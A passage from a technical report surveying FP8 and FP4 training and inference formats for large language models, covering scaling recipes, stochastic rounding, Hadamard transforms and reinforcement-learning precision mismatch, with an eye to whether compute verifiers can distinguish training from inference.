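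The share of computation done in FP8 depends on the model. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a small language model with the same approach on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards. FP8 operations made up 72% of the computation, and the rest ran in BF16 or FP32. Much of the rest, such as attention and normalisation, also occurs in inference, so a verifier would learn little from seeing it.

### How closely FP8 matched BF16

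Before the main run, DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 training on two smaller mixture-of-experts models, one with 16 billion weights trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion weights trained on about 0.9 trillion. The relative difference in loss stayed below 0.25% for both models, which DeepSeek considers well within the normal randomness of training.

This is strong evidence for the early part of training and weaker evidence for the rest. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of the full model because, as Zhao and colleagues note, exhaustive tests at that scale are too expensive. The larger test covered only about 6% as many tokens as the main run, so it left out the late stage, when rounding is most likely to erase updates. The FP32 master weights protect against this, however.

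Mishra and colleagues later trained a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, in a full-length run of 15 trillion tokens using MXFP8, the 8-bit MX format. The model's perplexity stayed within 0.5% of a BF16 version's throughout training, and it matched that version on a general knowledge test and nine reasoning tests. The researchers used 3,072 older chips without MXFP8 hardware and simulated the format by rounding BF16 numbers before each multiplication, so the run measured the effect on accuracy but not on speed.

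The two limits are about the same size. If a model's loss is near 2, a 0.25% change in loss is 0.005, which changes perplexity by about 0.5%.

FP8 may still make models slightly worse, even allowing for the randomness of training. *Puro-2B* compared FP8 with BF16 at five model sizes and found that validation loss was 0.0031 to 0.0039 higher with FP8 at every size. If the two formats were equally good and the runs independent, FP8 would do worse in all five cases only about one time in 32. But the difference hardly matters to a developer, because at the largest size FP8 training ran 1.36 times as fast as BF16 training, or 1.34 times after adjusting for the slightly worse model.

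### Later recipes

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do in hardware much of what DeepSeek had to do in software. Their Tensor Cores take MXFP8 blocks together with the scale factors, so software no longer has to move partial sums elsewhere to apply the scales.

Even with hardware support, a detail such as how scale factors are rounded can disrupt training. The original MX standard in effect rounded its power-of-two scale factors down. Suppose the largest value in a block is 500. Dividing by 448, the largest value E4M3 can store, gives 1.12, which rounds down to a scale of 1. The chip then clips 500 to 448, an error of about 10%. Rounding up to a scale of 2 turns 500 into 250, which E4M3 stores as 256 and decodes to 512, an error of 2.4%. Mishra and colleagues had trouble training an 843-million-weight model with the original rule, and rounding up solved the problem.

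In 2025 NVIDIA compared the four main recipes for FP8 training.

| Recipe | What one scale factor covers | Numerical stability, as NVIDIA rates it | Where NVIDIA recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed scaling | A whole array, using recent history | Moderate | Small dense models on Hopper chips |
| Current scaling | A whole array, using its present values | Good | Medium-sized models on Hopper chips |
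| Sub-channel scaling | A configurable block, such as 128×128 | High | Mixture-of-experts models on Hopper and Blackwell chips |
| MXFP8 | 32 neighbouring values | High | All models on Blackwell chips |

DeepSeek used sub-channel scaling. In NVIDIA's tests, recipes with one scale per array were faster at the multiplication itself, but their loss fluctuated slightly more, while the loss with block scaling closely followed the BF16 curve.

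NVIDIA compared the speed of two of the recipes with BF16 for complete training runs. On H100 chips, current scaling was 1.30 times as fast as BF16 for a model with 8 billion weights, 1.43 times for 70 billion and 1.53 times for 405 billion. On Blackwell chips, MXFP8 was between 1.28 and 1.37 times as fast. The speedup is less than the theoretical factor of two because converting numbers, moving data and running the remaining operations in higher precision all take time. It grows with model size because matrix multiplication makes up more of the work in larger models.

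Other engineering can matter more than the number format. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling 2.0, a family of models from Inclusion AI. For the largest model, which has a trillion weights, the first FP8 version of the training software reached 16.9% of the chips' theoretical speed. Better scheduling, faster communication between chips and other changes raised this to 31.4%, a larger improvement than any NVIDIA measured from switching to FP8.

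### How common FP8 pretraining has become

Several developers say they used FP8 for *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The largest example since Inflection and DeepSeek is Ling 2.0, a family of three models with 16 billion, 103 billion and a trillion weights. Inclusion AI pretrained on 20 trillion tokens with the same 1×128 and 128×128 groups as DeepSeek, and reports the same gap to BF16, at most 0.25% after 900 billion tokens. It describes the models as trained "entirely in FP8 precision", which probably means from start to finish rather than in every operation, since the method follows DeepSeek's. The translation company DeepL also used FP8 for its language models, on a cluster of 544 H100 chips.

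The evidence for some other models is second-hand. Mishra and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models and Meta's Llama 4 used FP8, with a few blocks of layers left in higher precision. NVIDIA says the software company Zoho also used FP8, as did iGenius, which continued the pretraining of a 355-billion-weight model in FP8 while keeping sensitive layers in BF16.

BF16 is still in use. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in it, according to *low precision training*. In September 2025, *InfiR2*, which presents its own FP8 recipe, called BF16 the de facto standard for training large models. In March 2026, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* described BF16 as standard practice for mixed-precision training in general, but FP8 as "essential for efficient large-scale MoE training" (MoE means mixture of experts). These statements are compatible if FP8 has spread fastest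 among the largest MoE models, where it saves the most. DeepSeek-V3 and Ling 2.0 would fit that pattern.

There seems to be no published count of how many large runs still use BF16. That number can't be worked out from the models named here, because most come from papers and company posts that promote FP8, and many developers of closed models say little about their number formats. A verifier would therefore have to guess how likely a large training run is to use FP8.

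In the earlier invented example, heavy 16-bit arithmetic appeared in 95% of training jobs and 5% of inference jobs, so its absence would divide the odds of training by 19. If enough developers moved to FP8 that only 60% of training jobs used heavy 16-bit arithmetic, its absence would divide the odds by about 2.4. The verifier would then have little reason to rule out training on a chip working mostly in 8 bits.

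## Can large models be trained in 4 bits?

NVIDIA has pretrained a model with 550 billion weights mostly in FP4, so training in 4 bits works at large scale. However, all the FP4 runs that NVIDIA has described kept some layers in 16 bits, and FP4 has usually produced a slightly higher loss than FP8 or BF16. FP4 is attractive because it is faster. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the peak speed of matrix multiplication in FP4 is twice that of FP8 on NVIDIA's GB200 chips and three times on the newer GB300 chips, both from the Blackwell generation.

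### Why 4 bits are harder than 8

FP4 has only fifteen values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Block scaling lets each small group of numbers use the whole set, but it doesn't add more values. A number that is 5 after scaling has to be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20%.

Outliers do more damage in FP4 than in FP8. The largest number in a block sets the scale, and any number less than 1/24 of its size rounds to zero, compared with about 1/460,000 in E4M3. A single very large activation or gradient can therefore cause most of its block to round to zero.

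Gradients also suffer from *rounding bias*. When many rounded numbers are added, errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low tend to cancel, but errors that always go the same way accumulate. Suppose a weight's gradient is the sum of 1,000 contributions, each 0.2 on the FP4 scale. Rounding to nearest turns each one into 0, so the total is 0 instead of 200. Stochastic rounding stores each one as 0.5 about 40% of the time and as 0 otherwise, so the total is typically within about 8 of 200. Training repeats sums like this at every update, so a consistent bias can push the weights the wrong way for the whole run.

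### Methods from 2020 to 2025

Researchers worked on 4-bit training before chips supported it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2020 paper, *Ultra-low precision 4-bit training of deep neural networks*. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) begins its survey of such methods with LUQ, from 2021. LUQ used INT4 for weights and activations and FP4 for gradients, and it rounded the smallest gradients at random so that the rounded values would be correct on average.

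Several groups published methods for language models in 2025, and most used FP4 for only part of the computation or added a correction in higher precision. One used FP4 for the forward pass of some layers and FP8 for everything else. Another clipped outlier activations and processed the clipped part separately in higher precision. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* used FP4 only in the backward pass. It combined stochastic rounding with a transform that spreads outliers out, and came close to the quality of BF16 training on models with up to 6.7 billion weights. The paper estimated that the backward pass would run 30% faster than in FP8.

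*FP4 All the Way* (2025) went further and put both inputs of all three matrix multiplications into FP4. It tested stochastic rounding on each of the six inputs in turn, using a model with 350 million weights. Stochastic rounding lowered the loss when applied to gradients, or to activations in the multiplication that produces weight gradients, and raised it when applied to any other input.

The paper that introduced the Quartet method offered a way to understand these results. It linked rounding error in the forward pass to how well a model uses its weights, and bias in the backward pass to how well it uses its training data. On this account, the forward pass needs the smallest possible error, and the backward pass needs errors that average to zero.

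### The NVFP4 format

NVIDIA designed NVFP4 to lose less information in each block than MXFP4. Its blocks are half the size, so an outlier affects fewer neighbours, and its E4M3 scales are not limited to powers of two.

The finer scale matters when the ideal scale for a block is just above one that MXFP4 can store. If the block's largest value is 3.1, mapping it to 6, the largest FP4 value, takes a scale of about 0.517. MXFP4 has to round this up to 1, so 3.1 becomes 3, the values 4 and 6 go unused, and numbers below 0.25 in magnitude become zero. NVFP4 can store a scale close to 0.517, so the largest value maps to 6 and only numbers below about 0.13 become zero.

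E4M3 scales have a drawback, which is their narrow range. The smallest positive number in E4M3 is about 0.002, so it could not hold the scale for a block of gradients near 10⁻⁸. NVFP4 therefore adds one FP32 scale for the whole array. For an array *x* and a block *b* within it, the two scales are:

$$s = \frac{6 \times 448}{\max |x|}, \qquad s_b = \text{E4M3}\!\left(\frac{\max_b |x|}{6} \times s\right)$$

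The largest value in E4M3 is 448, so the block containing the array's largest value gets the largest possible scale. To recover a number, the chip multiplies its FP4 value by *s_b* and divides by *s*.

If the largest value in the whole array is 1, *s* is 2,688. For the block whose largest value is 0.09, the ideal block scale is 0.015. Multiplying that by *s* gives 40.32, which E4M3 stores as 40. The value 0.09 becomes 6 in FP4 and decodes to about 0.0893, an error of 0.8%. MXFP4 stored the same value as 0.09375, an error of 4.2%.

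NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per value, because every 16 four-bit values share an 8-bit scale. This makes it 3.6 times smaller than BF16. The FP32 scale adds almost nothing. One of the larger weight arrays in the 12-billion-weight model that NVIDIA trained has 5,120 × 20,480 entries, about 105 million, so its single FP32 scale adds 0.0000003 bits per value. NVIDIA's training method needs only about 4.03 bits per weight because it gives each 16×16 square of weights a single scale, but the software copies that scale for each row of 16 when it passes the weights to the matrix units.

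### NVIDIA's 2025 method

NVIDIA's training method, published in September 2025, puts most linear layers into NVFP4 and adds four measures, each aimed at a different error.

Some layers stay in BF16 because training diverged when every linear layer ran in FP4. The last layers were more sensitive to FP4 than the first. A test model with 1.2 billion weights trained stably when its last four blocks of layers were in BF16, but not when its first four were instead. The engineers also measured larger errors in the weight gradients of the last layers. For the 12-billion-weight model, they cautiously kept the first two and the last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, about 16% of the linear layers.

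*Random Hadamard transforms* deal with outliers. A Hadamard matrix contains only entries of equal size, half of them negative in most rows, and multiplying 16 numbers by it replaces each with a signed sum of all 16, divided by 4. Suppose one gradient in a block is 24 and the others lie between −0.9 and 0.9. FP4 would store the others as fifteen zeros. After the transform, the 24 contributes plus or minus 6 to every entry and the largest entry is around 7. The small gradients move each entry up or down a little, and some of that movement survives rounding. The chip transforms both inputs of a multiplication, and the two transforms cancel inside it:

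$$(AH)(H^{\top}B) = AB$$

The word "random" refers to sign flips that the software adds to keep outliers from lining up by chance with the pattern of the matrix. NVIDIA's engineers transformed only the inputs to the weight-gradient multiplication. On the 1.2-billion-weight model, transforming the inputs to the other two multiplications made the loss worse.

Two-dimensional scaling gives each weight the same rounded value in the forward and backward passes. The backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, but transposed, so groups of 16 neighbours along a row become groups along a column. If each group had its own scale, the chip would round the same weight differently in the two passes, and the gradients would be computed with slightly different weights from the predictions. Scaling the weights in square 16×16 blocks avoids this mismatch. Activations and gradients keep the finer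 1×16 groups.

Stochastic rounding of gradients removes the bias. The 1.2-billion-weight model trained stably when the engineers rounded gradients at random, but diverged when they rounded weights or activations this way.

To check that the 12-billion-weight model needed all four measures, the engineers resumed training several times from a copy made after 3.43 trillion tokens, weakening or removing one measure each time. The loss got worse in every case, although training remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16. Some choices that showed no effect on the small test model mattered on the larger one. For example, the random sign flips made no difference at 1.2 billion weights but improved the loss at 12 billion.

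Outside the linear layers, NVIDIA's method kept much the same operations in BF16 or FP32 as DeepSeek-V3 did. It stored the master weights, the accumulated weight gradients and Adam's averages in FP32. DeepSeek had stored Adam's averages in BF16, so NVIDIA's 4-bit run kept more 32-bit numbers per weight than DeepSeek's 8-bit run did.

The layers left in BF16 also take a large share of the time. Suppose they account for 16% of the multiplications in linear layers, and the other 84% run in FP4. At peak speed, a GB200 is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, so if the BF16 layers take 16 units of time, the FP4 layers take 21. The chip then spends 43% of its multiplication time in BF16, and the job runs 2.7 times as fast as it would entirely in BF16, or 1.35 times as fast as it would entirely in FP8. A verifier who could see the formats would find a mixture of 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

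### The 10-trillion-token run

In its main test, NVIDIA trained two versions of the 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens each, one in NVFP4 and the other in FP8 with DeepSeek's kind of block scaling. The model uses attention in only a few layers and relies mostly on Mamba layers, which summarise the preceding text in a fixed amount of memory.

The NVFP4 version's validation loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 version's for the first 80% of training. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% when the learning rate fell. DeepSeek had measured a gap of at most 0.25% between FP8 and BF16, so the gap between 4 and 8 bits was about six times the gap between 8 and 16.

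The two models' test scores were closer than expected from the loss. The engineers ran both finished models in BF16 and averaged two to five tests in each category.

| Category | Trained in FP8 | Trained in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Commonsense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

The NVFP4 model did better in three categories and worse in two. NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests caused the gap of nearly three points in code, which is plausible but unproven.

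Developers who want the lower loss can switch to higher precision near the end of training. When NVIDIA's engineers moved the model to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, its loss matched the FP8 version's. Switching only the forward pass at that point cut the gap to about 0.5%, with 6% of all computation in higher precision. Switching only the backward pass didn't help, which conflicts with *FP4 All the Way*, where the gain came from the backward pass.

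NVIDIA also compared its NVFP4 format with MXFP4, using an 8-billion-weight model, a trillion tokens and the same four measures. The loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model.

### Which ingredients are necessary

Others soon proposed changes to NVIDIA's method. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared the competing methods using the same software, type of chip and data. The researchers work at NVIDIA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, and some of them had developed the methods. They trained a dense model with 8 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, of which each token uses about 3 billion. Their longest runs covered a trillion tokens.

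They started from NVIDIA's 2025 method and replaced its parts one at a time. Each change lowered the mixture-of-experts model's loss, and they named the final combination Mosaic NVFP4.

- Weights get a scale for each 1×16 group instead of each 16×16 square. For the backward pass, the software starts from the weights that it has already rounded for the forward pass and rounds them again in the other direction, which keeps the two versions close.
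- Hadamard transforms cover both backward multiplications, in groups of 128 values, and the random signs change during training.
- A method called MS-EDEN replaces stochastic rounding for gradients. It rotates the numbers at random and then corrects the scale of each block so that the result is right on average, with less error than stochastic rounding of the individual FP4 values.
- Weights and activations use *Four Over Six*, which maps the largest value in a block to either 4 or 6, whichever gives the smaller error. If a block contains 0.06 and 0.05, mapping 0.06 to 6 turns 0.05 into 0.04, while mapping it to 4 turns 0.05 into 0.045.

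After a trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model's training loss was just under 0.81% above that of a BF16 version, compared with about 1.2% for NVIDIA's 2025 method. For the dense model, the new method reduced the gap from about 1.4% to just under 1.2%. Repeated runs differed by 0.06% or less, so the improvements are real, but they hardly showed in test scores. Across six test categories for each model, only two of the twelve differences exceeded the noise, both in favour of the new method.

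Keeping some linear layers in high precision turned out to be necessary. With every linear layer in FP4, the dense model diverged after about 300 billion tokens, even with all the other improvements. A close variant of the method had worked without any high-precision layers, but only on small models in short runs. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that FP4 cannot represent something the last layers need, and that better rounding does not help. The other measures reduce the loss, but their exact form is not settled. For example, NVIDIA's 2025 method used two-dimensional scaling to keep the weights consistent, but rounding twice served the same purpose and gave a lower loss.

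The comparison also casts doubt on much of the earlier evidence, because the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Short experiments can show that a method fails badly, but not which of several stable methods will do best in a long run.

### FP4 training on AMD and Huawei chips

AMD's MI355X chips also do FP4 arithmetic in hardware, in the MXFP4 format. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) used them to train Llama 3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, to a perplexity of 3.3, a standard benchmark target. They moved the three multiplications from FP8 to MXFP4 step by step and counted how many more tokens the model needed to reach the target than with FP8 throughout.

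| Multiplications in MXFP4 | No extra measure | Stochastic rounding | Random Hadamard | Hadamard without random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% |
| Forward and activation gradients | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% | Did not converge | Did not converge | 8–9% |

As in NVIDIA's work, weight gradients were the weak point. But stochastic rounding and random signs both made matters worse, which seems to contradict NVIDIA's findings. Part of the conflict may come from the design of the tests. Cim and colleagues report each measure on its own, and NVIDIA's engineers also found that training eventually diverged when they used stochastic rounding alone. The two studies also differ in number formats and run lengths. Cim and colleagues warn that their recipe may not carry over to other models.

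Their paper also measured speed on a complete run. Each training step was 20% faster than in FP8, but the extra tokens reduced the gain over the whole run to 9–10%. This is far below FP4's theoretical twofold speedup. NVIDIA's 2025 paper did not try to measure the actual speedup.

Huawei's Ascend chips do not yet support FP4 arithmetic, so Taghian and colleagues at Huawei simulated it in BF16 to test HiFloat4, a format the company is considering for future chips. In HiFloat4, 64 values share 32 bits of scales at three levels, for a total of 4.5 bits per value, as in NVFP4. The models had up to 30 billion weights. With no extra measures, HiFloat4's loss was 1.55% above that of the full-precision version. MXFP4's loss was 1.79% above with three such measures, and NVFP4's was 2.00% above. Adding a Hadamard transform brought HiFloat4 within about 1% of full precision.

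Like NVIDIA, Huawei was testing its own format, and its researchers left out two parts of NVIDIA's method, the high-precision layers and the two-dimensional scaling. They report that NVFP4 diverged without the FP32 scale for each array, but NVIDIA defines that scale as part of the format. With equal storage, the remaining accuracy gap between HiFloat4 and NVFP4 was only 0.08 to 0.14 percentage points. Stochastic rounding made HiFloat4 worse. The AMD recipe does not use it, and MS-EDEN does not apply it to individual values. A verifier who looked for stochastic rounding of gradients as a sign of training could therefore miss all three.

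### Models pretrained in FP4

NVIDIA says it pretrained two released models in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 120 billion weights, about 12 billion of them active for each token, pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. For both models, NVIDIA used its 2025 method and kept the last 15% of the network in higher precision, along with the embeddings and several kinds of projection. A third model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, started from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

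NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4 from start to finish. It tried switching a copy to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens, but the loss improved and the test scores did not, so it kept to NVFP4. The engineers also noticed that the number of weight gradients that were exactly zero kept growing, and by the end it equalled 7% of the model's weights. In a trial with the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after a trillion tokens. Many of these gradients were also tiny in BF16, below 10⁻¹², and the number of zeros fell back to the BF16 level when the engineers changed the format. This suggests that FP4 mostly discards gradients that had little effect, though the engineers think it may also make weak channels in the network fade faster.

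Nemotron 3 Ultra's training went less smoothly and diverged at about 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA traced the cause to the output layer's gradients, which engineers had started adding up in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. Rounding erased small contributions from an auxiliary part of the model. Training recovered when they went back to an earlier copy and restored FP32. Most of the run's arithmetic used 4 bits, but this sum needed more than 16.

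A second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA did not find the cause. Switching everything to BF16 did not fix it, so FP4 arithmetic at that point probably did not cause it, although the earlier FP4 training might have left the model fragile. The engineers went back to 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early and ended the run at 20 trillion.

To estimate how much FP4 raised the loss, NVIDIA took copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each one in BF16 for another 74 billion. The average gap in loss was below 0.4%, smaller than in the tests on smaller models. This may understate the effect of FP4, because the copies started from weights trained in FP4. For the first two copies, the gap was larger at the end of the 74 billion tokens than at the beginning, so longer BF16 training might have widened it further.

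A paper can describe its method as FP4 training even if it does no arithmetic in FP4. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports training at the scale of 671 billion weights on NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, which cannot multiply in FP4. The chips stored activations and sent them to each other in MXFP4, but did every matrix multiplication in FP8. This raised throughput by 12.5% over the paper's FP8 baseline.

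The format of a published model doesn't reliably show the format it was trained in either. NVIDIA released the base versions of Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra in BF16 but pretrained both in NVFP4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B runs with MXFP4 weights, and there are rumours that OpenAI also trained it in FP4, but Zhang and colleagues say that no public documentation of its training formats exists. Developers of closed models may be training in FP4 without disclosing it.

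### Larger models and longer runs

No published FP4 run has reached the size of the largest training runs. If Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining used as many operations per active weight as DeepSeek-V3's, it took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3's. In 2025 NVIDIA estimated that training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops, or from 10²⁵ to more than 10²⁶ operations. This estimate for Nemotron 3 Ultra is just below that range, and Inflection-2, trained in FP8, was already at the bottom of it in 2023.

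The longest 4-bit run with a complete higher-precision run for comparison is still the 12-billion-weight model's, at 10 trillion tokens. Nobody has published a matching full BF16 or FP8 run for a model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which would double the cost. Without one, it is hard to tell whether FP4 contributed to the unexplained divergence at 16 trillion tokens. Independent evidence is also limited at this scale, because both large models come from the company that designed the format and sells the chips.

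Agrusa and colleagues list other gaps, including post-training and models that handle images or sound. Reinforcement learning deserves the most attention because it often uses small updates that are sensitive to rounding.

However, an operator who wanted to disguise a training run would not need FP4 to match BF16. The published FP4 runs that converged typically had a loss one or two percent higher, or needed 8% to 27% more tokens than with FP8, and someone determined to break an agreement might well accept that.

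## Has inference moved towards the formats used in training?

Several of the largest open models now run in formats that developers also use for training. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, the format it had used to train the model, and OpenAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have since adapted models to 4-bit weights before release. Training and inference are closest in reinforcement learning, where one job both generates text and updates weights, and learning can become unstable if these two steps round numbers differently.

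### Weights released in their training format

DeepSeek published only FP8 weights for DeepSeek-V3, because its software trains in FP8, and supplied a script to convert them to BF16 for experiments. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the files use the same 128×128 block scaling as training. The published weights are therefore in the same format as the FP8 copy that the software made from the master weights at every training step.

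Chips also send activations to the model's experts in FP8 and return them in BF16, both in training and in serving. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this communication takes about 121 microseconds per layer for 32 tokens. Using BF16 in both directions would take 161 microseconds.

### Models trained to run in 4 bits

Rounding a finished model's weights to 4 bits saves more memory but can reduce accuracy. According to the model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a mixture of experts with a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the loss is often substantial for models that reason at length before answering. Moonshot AI avoided this with *quantization-aware training*, which trains the model with its weights already rounded.

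If INT4 values stand for multiples of 0.1 and a master weight is 0.24, the forward pass uses 0.2, so the loss includes the effect of rounding. The optimizer updates the 0.24, as in other mixed-precision training. Rounding has no useful gradient, since a small change in the weight usually doesn't change the rounded value. The software therefore computes the gradient at the rounded value and applies it to the master weight as if no rounding had happened.

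Moonshot AI did this only in *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, and only for the experts' weights. The model generates text about twice as fast in INT4, and the company ran all its benchmarks in that format. Moonshot calls the speedup lossless, but the model card includes no comparison with an unrounded version, only with competitors and an older Kimi model.

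OpenAI post-trained both gpt-oss models with the expert weights in MXFP4, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so at least the later part of training used 4-bit weights. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes using the format to train the smaller model's architecture on a standard benchmark. The best recipe reached a validation loss of 3.3350, compared with 3.3283 in BF16, and needed 5% more steps than BF16 to reach the benchmark's target.

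*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek added 4-bit weights without changing its FP8 training software. In post-training, the software rounds the FP32 master weights of the experts to MXFP4, then converts the result to FP8 for the multiplications. The second conversion is lossless because FP8 has enough digits for every FP4 value and enough range to cover the differences between the scales of the small FP4 blocks inside each 128×128 FP8 block. E4M3 allows those scales to differ by a factor of up to 16,384, and DeepSeek checked that its weights stayed within this limit.

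According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, most users get the two V4 models with experts in FP4 and most other weights in FP8, while the base versions, released as they were after pretraining, are in FP8. But weights stored in FP4 are not necessarily multiplied in FP4. NVIDIA lists Hopper chips, which cannot multiply in FP4, as test hardware for the larger model, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives the same peak speed on existing chips for FP4 times FP8 as for FP8 times FP8. A verifier who could see only the multiplications would find mostly 8-bit arithmetic in both training and serving.

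Integer weights are also becoming a less reliable sign of inference. The model card for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a successor with 2.8 trillion weights, lists MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations instead of INT4. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot AI used this combination from supervised fine-tuning onwards.

### What still runs in 16 bits

Models that developers describe as 4-bit still use a good deal of 16-bit arithmetic. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that OpenAI left attention, the router, the embeddings and the output head of gpt-oss out of MXFP4, and that Moonshot AI kept the same parts of Kimi K2 Thinking, plus the shared experts and dense layers, in BF16.

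The parts of a model kept in 16 bits take up little memory but do a larger share of the computation. In gpt-oss-120b, the experts hold 98% of the weights, and the published file size of 60.8 GiB matches storing those weights at 4.25 bits each and the rest at 16 bits. But each token uses only about 5.1 billion of the model's 117 billion weights. Attention and the output head make up about 1.5 billion of those, so roughly 30% of the weights used for each token are in 16 bits.

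Activations are harder than weights to convert to 4 bits. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), which presents a compression method for NVIDIA's Rubin chips, reports that converting gpt-oss-20b's activations to FP4 lowered its accuracy on a science test, and that the method recovered much of the loss. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) addresses the same problem for NVFP4.

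DeepSeek has also moved the cache of results for earlier tokens to FP4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes post-training the model to work with this format, which nearly halved the size of the main cache compared with FP8. The chip converts the cached values back before using them, so the format saves memory but doesn't reduce arithmetic. A second cache, for the most recent tokens, stayed in FP8 because it was more sensitive to rounding.

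Using 16 bits throughout seems to do little for accuracy in itself. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, researchers at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore ran a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model in three formats on competition mathematics. With up to 32,000 tokens per answer, it scored 62.4% on one test in BF16, 63.1% in FP16 and 62.4% in FP32. This suggests that operators would choose 16 bits mainly to avoid quantizing a model or to keep its output consistent with another system. It is hard to tell how many commercial services still run whole models in BF16.

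### Reinforcement learning combines both workloads

Consistency matters most in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning and coding. The job repeats a cycle:

1. Inference software generates several answers to each question. Engineers call these *rollouts*.
2. A grader, such as a program that checks a mathematical result, gives each answer a reward.
3. Training software works out how likely the model was to give each answer, then updates the weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely.
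4. The system copies the new weights to the inference software.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a large mixture of experts, reports that generation takes most of the time for such a model. Developers therefore use inference software built for speed, and its numerical results differ slightly from those of the training software even with the same weights.

Changing the order of addition is enough to cause this. Suppose the software adds 0.6 twice to 256 and stores every partial result in BF16, whose values are 2 apart at that size. Each sum rounds back to 256. If it adds the two 0.6s first, it gets 1.2, and the total rounds to 258. In FP16, where values near 256 are 0.25 apart, the two orders give 257 and 257.25.

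The differences bias the learning step. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the training software assigns to an answer *y*, μ(*y*) the probability in the inference software, and *R*(*y*) the reward. The update should average over answers drawn from π, but the answers come from μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

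Small errors add up because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the two programs disagree by about 1% per token in random directions, their probabilities for an 8,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of about 2.4.

Software can correct the bias by weighting each answer by π(*y*)/μ(*y*), a method called *importance sampling*. For long answers, the weights vary so much that learning becomes slow and noisy. The usual implementations also need an extra forward pass, which adds about 25% to the computation needed for training.

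### The proposal to run both halves in FP16

Researchers at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore proposed replacing BF16 with FP16 in both training and inference. FP16 has three more fraction bits, and its narrower range matters less in fine-tuning because pretraining has already settled the size of the weights and activations. They measured a mismatch between training and inference, over whole answers, that was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16.

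They designed a test on which a sound method should score almost perfectly. They started with a set of mathematics problems and kept the 1,460 that their 1.5-billion-weight model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so that every problem was within its reach. They then trained the model on these problems using two software packages.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Stability |
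|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common algorithm, without correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% in the two packages | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a correction for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a correction for each whole answer | BF16 | 95% | Stable, but slow to improve |
| Basic algorithm with importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The researchers also varied the formats for training and generation separately. When training ran in BF16, more precise generation kept the run stable for longer. With FP32 generation the run did not collapse at all, but generation took almost three times as long. Using FP16 for both training and generation gave the smallest mismatch with no loss of speed.

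FP16 also did better than BF16 with other models. A 3-billion-weight model became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but not in FP16. A 30-billion-weight mixture of experts reached higher accuracy in FP16, and a dense 14-billion-weight model improved faster. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the researchers acknowledge that FP16's range might cause overflows in very large ones. They also expect some developers to choose FP8 for its speed.

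### Matching the formats in 8 and 4 bits

Other developers match training and inference at lower precision, which also makes generation faster. The team behind A.X K2 used the same block-scaled FP8 recipe in its training and inference software because differences between recipes made learning unstable. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for reinforcement learning, cites its developers' guides to FP8 (November 2025), INT4 (January 2026), and MXFP8 and NVFP4 (July 2026).

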